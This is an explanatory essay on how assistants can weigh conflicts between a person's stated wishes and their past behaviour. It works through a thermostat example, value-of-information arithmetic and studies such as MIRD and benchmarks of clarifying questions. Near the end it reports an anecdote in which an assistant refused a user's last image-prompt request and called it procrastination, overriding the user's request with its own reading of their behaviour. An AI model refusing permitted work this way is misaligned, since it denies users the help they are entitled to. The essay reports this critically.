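Suppose the housemate thinks the heating is as likely to be for the source of the words, such as a guest, as for the source of the actions, such as the host. The two estimates differ by 5.92 degrees before rounding. The table is calculated as if both estimates were exact.

| Setting | Squared error if the words matter | Squared error if the actions matter | Average squared error | Chance of being within 2 degrees |
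|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18.4 | 35.1 | 0 | 17.5 | 50% |
| 21.3 (midpoint) | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 0% |
| 24.3 | 0 | 35.1 | 17.5 | 50% |

The midpoint has half the average squared error of either source's temperature. If any error above 2 degrees counts as a failure, the midpoint always fails because it is almost 3 degrees from both temperatures, so the housemate should choose one of them. If the harm is proportional to the error, every setting from 18.4 to 24.3 degrees does the same harm on average. A compromise is therefore better only if large errors are disproportionately bad.

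When words and actions have separate sources, their average shouldn't be treated as an estimate of one goal, but acting on it can sometimes be a reasonable hedge. The housemate can set the heating to 21.3 without believing that anybody wants 21.3.

The hedge also differs from the 19.7-degree average, which assumes a single wish, because it weights each source by the probability that it is the one that matters, not by its reliability. To minimise expected squared error, a housemate who is 80 per cent sure that the heating is for the guest should choose 23.1 degrees, however precisely the host turned the dial.

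The housemate doesn't know either temperature exactly. Under squared error this doesn't affect the choice, because the uncertainty adds the same amount to the expected squared error of every setting. It does matter if errors above 2 degrees count as failures. With the uncertainty included, 18.4 succeeds about 50 per cent of the time, 24.3 about 37 per cent and 21.3 about 21 per cent. The housemate knows the temperature behind the actions more precisely, so 18.4 is the better choice even when the two temperatures are equally likely to be the right target.

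If the host and the guest will both be in the room, 21.3 may again be sensible, this time as a compromise. The housemate knows that both people count and has to settle their disagreement. *Vision* (2026), a paper on assistants that offer help unprompted, suggests that shared assistants could store each person's preference separately from the procedure for reconciling them. The assistant could then ask someone whose preference it doesn't know, and apply the procedure when it knows that two people want different things.

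### What a question is worth

The housemate could also ask, "Is the heating for you or for the guest?" A reliable answer removes the squared error of 8.8 that the midpoint would bring, so by that measure asking is best whenever the trouble of asking is less bad than leaving the room about 3 degrees off. If any error above 2 degrees counts as a failure instead, asking raises the chance of success from a half to one, so it is worthwhile when the trouble of asking is less than half as bad as a failure.

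*Value of Information* (2026) turns this reasoning into a general rule for AI agents. For each possible question, the agent works out how good its best action would be after each answer it might get. It averages these values, then subtracts the value of its best action now and a penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest result and acts once no result is positive.

At the thermostat, if q is the probability that the words matter, the value of a perfectly reliable answer is:

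value of asking = q(1 − q) × 35.1

At even odds this gives 8.8, but a housemate who is already 90 per cent sure gains only 3.2. An unreliable answer is also worth less. If a polite host names the wrong person one time in ten, the value at even odds falls to 5.6.

An agent can sometimes find out what a user wants by acting and seeing whether the user objects. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) counts the chance that the user will correct an action and let the agent try again as part of that action's value. If a cold guest would complain within minutes, the housemate loses little by trying 18.4. The argument is much weaker for a mistake that nobody can undo. OpenAI's guidance for its models, which *SpecEval* (2025) reproduces, makes a similar distinction. An assistant should typically attempt the task and say what information would help, unless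 a wrong assumption would do too much harm, as with a financial transaction or a message sent to the wrong person.

People seem to follow the general idea, if not the exact arithmetic. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) propose that people ask more often when their expected regret is higher. Expected regret is how much worse their best available action is, on average, than what they would do with full information. The midpoint has an expected regret of 8.8.

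In their first experiment, 125 people imagined situations such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. They could list everything, list only one kind of drink, or ask what the customer wanted. When there were many options, people asked more often if they didn't know the customer's taste. When there were few options, not knowing made them more likely to list everything but didn't clearly change how often they asked.

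In the second experiment, 120 people rated how likely they were to take various actions after a request such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" When there were two cabinets instead of one, the rating for asking which one was meant rose by about 20 points out of 100. Adding a third cabinet did not raise it further, although it increases the chance of guessing wrong from a half to two thirds. The rating rose by only about 4 points when a mistake would be more serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. In both experiments, people were uncertain because information was missing, not because anyone's words contradicted their behaviour.

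### When one of the inferences is wrong

These calculations assume that each estimate correctly describes someone. But the estimates can also conflict because the observer has misread either the words or the actions. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. A program that learns from language confidently infers that she prefers toast, and one that learns from choices infers just as confidently that she prefers cake. Alice may have said "toast" only to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation. Either way, at least one program has a wrong model of how her preferences produce her words or her choices.

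Multiplying the two likelihoods would be as unreliable here as it was when the person asked for coffee but took out the cocoa. Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that the agent should instead fall back on a broader distribution that reflects its uncertainty about what Alice wants.

They describe a preference as a reward function, a list of weights on features of the world, such as the number of cakes or slices of toast. The agent has to act before it knows the right weights, but it can learn more later. They want the combined distribution to have four properties.

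The set of candidate lists should include every list that takes each weight from one input or the other. If errors are fairly rare and affect the weights independently, each weight is probably right in at least one input, so one of these lists is probably the true one.

An assistant should also consider intermediate trade-offs between what a person says and what their actions suggest. Suppose Alice says she wants the shortest flight but has usually bought cheap ones, and an assistant can book a flight that takes 9 hours for $1, 5 hours for $2, 2 hours for $6 or 1 hour for $9. Her words favour the 1-hour flight, while her past choices favour the $1 flight. If saving an hour matters as much to her as saving a dollar, the 5-hour flight is best. An assistant that considers such trade-offs has a reason to check with her before booking.

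The distribution should be informative where the inputs agree. If both rewards would make a robot wash dishes with soap, the robot shouldn't have to ask about soap. Finally, the distribution should be balanced, so that the behaviours the two inputs support come up about equally often. Otherwise an input that uses larger numbers could outweigh the other.

### Mixing behaviours instead of weights

Their algorithm, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), combines what the two rewards would make an agent do. To produce one sample from the distribution, it goes through these steps:

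1. Draw a number b between 0 and 1 at random.
2. Simulate a set of behaviours. For each one, choose the first reward with probability b and the second otherwise, then simulate an agent that pursues the chosen reward with some noise.
3. Find the single reward function that best explains the whole set. Working backwards from behaviour to a reward in this way is called inverse reinforcement learning.
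4. Keep this reward function as the sample, and start again with a new b.

If b is close to 1 and the first reward is higher for toast, most of the simulated agents make toast, so the sampled reward is also higher for toast. If b is close to 0.5, the sampled reward is about equal for toast and cake. Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that an agent following any of these samples does at least as well, on average, as one following the worse of the two input rewards. A variant, MIRD-IF, chooses in step 2 among all the feature-by-feature mixtures.

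They compare both versions with five simpler methods. One assumes that each input is the true reward plus normal noise, which is reliability-weighted averaging of rewards. With equal noise, the resulting distribution is centred on the average of the two inputs and is equally wide whether they agree or conflict.

In the table, a "strong" method preserves agreement on each feature separately. A "medium" method preserves agreement only if the two inputs lead to the same behaviour overall, and a "weak" method only if all the mixtures lead to the same behaviour.

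| Method | Includes all mixtures | Includes intermediate trade-offs | Informative | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the two rewards | No | No | Medium | No |
| Assume normal noise | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Blend the two inputs at random | No | No | Medium | Roughly |
| Blend all the mixtures at random | Yes | Yes | Weak | Roughly |
| Pick one mixture at random | Yes | No | Weak | Yes |
| MIRD | No | No | Strong | Yes |
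| MIRD-IF | Yes | Yes | Weak | Yes |

The experiments used a simulated kitchen on a small grid. The agent could turn flour into dough and dough into cake or toast, or turn the flour directly into pasta. It could not undo any of these steps. The planning program avoided actions that would make it harder to satisfy rewards that were still possible.

In one test, one input gave reward only for cake and the other only for toast. The sensible action was to make dough, which both dishes need, and then stop. When the rewards were added, the agent always made toast, which had the larger weight. With MIRD and MIRD-IF, the agent made toast at the expense of cake least often, although it sometimes did nothing.

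When both inputs favoured cake, the agent baked one under every method except the one that assumes normal noise. That method's distribution for the value of cake had a mean of about 0.55 and a standard deviation of about 0.71, which leaves a 22 per cent chance that Alice dislikes cake. The agent was too cautious because the distribution's width did not reflect the agreement between the inputs, just as the housemate is overconfident when the width does not reflect a conflict.

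In a further test, both inputs gave pasta a small value, while one gave cake a large value and the other gave toast a large value. MIRD made dough and so could no longer make pasta, which neither input would have led the agent to make. MIRD-IF kept the flour so that pasta was still possible, because both large values might be mistakes. Which choice is better depends on how far the agent should trust the behaviour its inputs favour, and the algorithm cannot determine that.

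The dough example suggests that the housemate can act before compromising between the two estimates or choosing one. If the room is at 15 degrees in the afternoon, it needs more heat under both estimates, so the housemate can turn the heating on at once and put off the decision until the room reaches 18.4.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues did not test the distributions on an agent that asks questions, and no people took part. Each sample requires a full round of inverse reinforcement learning in a fully known world, which could be far too slow in a realistic setting. *QuickLAP* (2025) addressed a somewhat different problem and included a user study, which compared a learner that used both language and physical corrections with learners that used only one. The combined learner inferred what people wanted more accurately than either of the others. This supports using both channels, but this kind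 of comparison doesn't isolate cases where the two conflict.

### One wide belief or two labelled goals

Suppose the housemate adopts a simple widened belief, that there is one wanted temperature and it is equally likely to be anywhere from 18.4 to 24.3 degrees. The housemate could instead keep two labelled goals, 18.4 for the host and 24.3 for the guest, with even odds on which one matters. Both beliefs have a mean of 21.3 degrees, but their consequences differ.

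| At a setting of 21.3 | One wide belief | Two labelled goals |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error | 2.9 | 8.8 |
| Chance of being within 2 degrees | 68% | 0% |

A housemate who widens the belief when there are really two goals will think the midpoint is fairly safe and see much less reason to ask. If the guest then cancels, a housemate who labelled the goals can switch to 18.4, but one who kept only a range from 18.4 to 24.3 has no record that the upper end was the guest's.

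Labelling the goals as the host's or the guest's leaves out the temperatures in between. If the host exaggerated and wants 21, neither label is right, and asking whether the heating is for the host or the guest invites a misleading answer. Asking for a temperature would avoid this. The labels also make each estimate look like somebody's real preference, even if one came from a joke.

Words and behaviour sometimes differ because they are about different things. Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed data from 1,396 people who said how much seven attributes of AI responses mattered to them, then rated 29,347 responses. People who prioritised an attribute gave higher ratings to models that others perceived as strong on it, but they did not favour responses that scored higher on text-based measures of it. Whether people's ratings matched their words depended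 on how the researchers measured the attribute. A system that had only the text-based measures might have widened its estimate of people's preferences to cover both their words and their ratings, even though the measures had produced the conflict.

The housemate may have misread a single wish or correctly read two separate ones, and can give some probability to each explanation. This is safer than committing to either, but it requires remembering both cues and their context.

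### Assistants with a request and a record

Few studies from 2025 or 2026 seem to put an AI assistant in the housemate's position, with an instruction that conflicts with what the same person has done. The closest is probably *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, for which Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote 541 cases about 40 invented people. In each case, an assistant's stored memories conflict and nothing in them resolves the conflict. In 193 cases, a preference depends on a context that the request leaves out. In 121, the person keeps changing their behaviour, and in 227, sources disagree. Those sources include people's own accounts, inferences from their behaviour and official records, so only some of the 227 cases set words against actions.

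Five language models each received the memories and an ordinary request for help. Two other models then scored the responses from 0 to 4 on five aspects: noticing the conflict, explaining it, showing the right amount of confidence, asking for the missing information, and staying faithful to the memories. No model averaged more than 15 points out of 20. All five scored lowest on asking for the missing information. They often described the conflict and then gave advice as if it were resolved.

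Yang and colleagues also tried fixed rules, such as following the latest behaviour or always trusting the same kind of source. These rules commit to one answer however uncertain it is. Under an alternative policy, the model first identifies what is uncertain, then chooses whether to commit, give conditional advice, ask, check a source, wait, or try something reversible. With this policy, all three models tested gave advice that better matched the evidence, but one improved little overall because it covered less of what mattered for the decision.

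The scores are a limited guide to good decisions. Nobody answered the models' questions, and a well-aimed question raises the score with no deduction for the trouble of asking it. A housemate who set 21.3 without asking because the host was asleep would score badly.

The study also shows that labels are easily lost. Four memory systems that extracted memories from long conversations kept the complete conflict in 46 to 92 per cent of cases. In the other cases, they often kept useful facts about the person but lost the context or source that made the facts conflict.

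Assistants do much better when the designers decide in advance which side should take priority. In *Beyond Preference Following*, Ji, Sun and Lu (2026) gave three language models 64 rewriting tasks along with a profile of the user's writing preferences. In the direct conflicts, following the profile would break an explicit requirement of the request, and the models were supposed to put the request first. They met the request in 524 of 576 responses. In 21, they failed the task and followed the conflicting preference, and 19 of those came from one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The profiles stated the preferences outright, so the models didn't have to infer them from behaviour, and the study did not test whether they would ask.

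Ji and colleagues also paired each of the 64 tasks with a preference that competed only with a softer goal, such as putting the main point first. The models met the requirements and followed the preference in 70 per cent of these responses. But these successful compromises scored 0.3 to 0.7 points lower for quality, on a five-point scale, than responses written without a profile. The loss was largest when the preference changed the order of the information. A response can partly satisfy both sides and serve neither very well, like the midpoint at the thermostat.

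Models may also differ in whether they favour a person's words or actions when the two conflict. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, 267 people chose between lotteries and wrote instructions for an AI system that would choose for them. Predictions from 13 past choices matched 74 per cent of their later decisions, and predictions from the instructions matched 71 per cent. When the choices and instructions pointed to different lotteries, Claude was more likely than GPT to follow the instructions. Average accuracy was so similar that neither tendency is clearly better, and about a quarter of the people were easier to predict from their instructions.

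Anecdotes from outside experiments describe assistants favouring a user's past behaviour over their current request. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) describes a user who asked for one last image prompt. The assistant refused because the user had already announced several "final" attempts that day, and it called the requests procrastination. It may have been right about the user's behaviour, but it decided for itself that the behaviour should override the request.

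There is more evidence on whether assistants ask when information is missing. In *MIGU*, a robot combines speech with pointing and asks a question when the combined evidence is inconclusive. Asking raised its success rate by 8.4 percentage points, to 91.7 per cent. Such a rule works for ambiguity but could miss a contradiction, because multiplying two conflicting beliefs can produce a confident wrong answer, in which case the robot would not ask.

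Agents that operate phones and computers tend to ask users too few questions. In *iPrefBench* (2026), the best agent obtained 44.3 per cent of the details it could learn only by asking the user. Adding a separate step for questions raised this share and the success rate, but more of the questions were unnecessary. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra asked questions in 23.0 per cent of cases on information-finding tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8 per cent, while no other model exceeded 5 per cent. Across all models and tasks, 53 per cent of the questions were about something the user had already said.

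Even a well-chosen question did not guarantee a better result. On the same tasks, agents that asked about a requirement the user had left out then met it in only 10 of 33 cases. When users included those requirements in the original request, agents met them 61 per cent of the time. The value of 8.8 for asking a question in the thermostat example assumes that the housemate gets a clear answer and acts on it.
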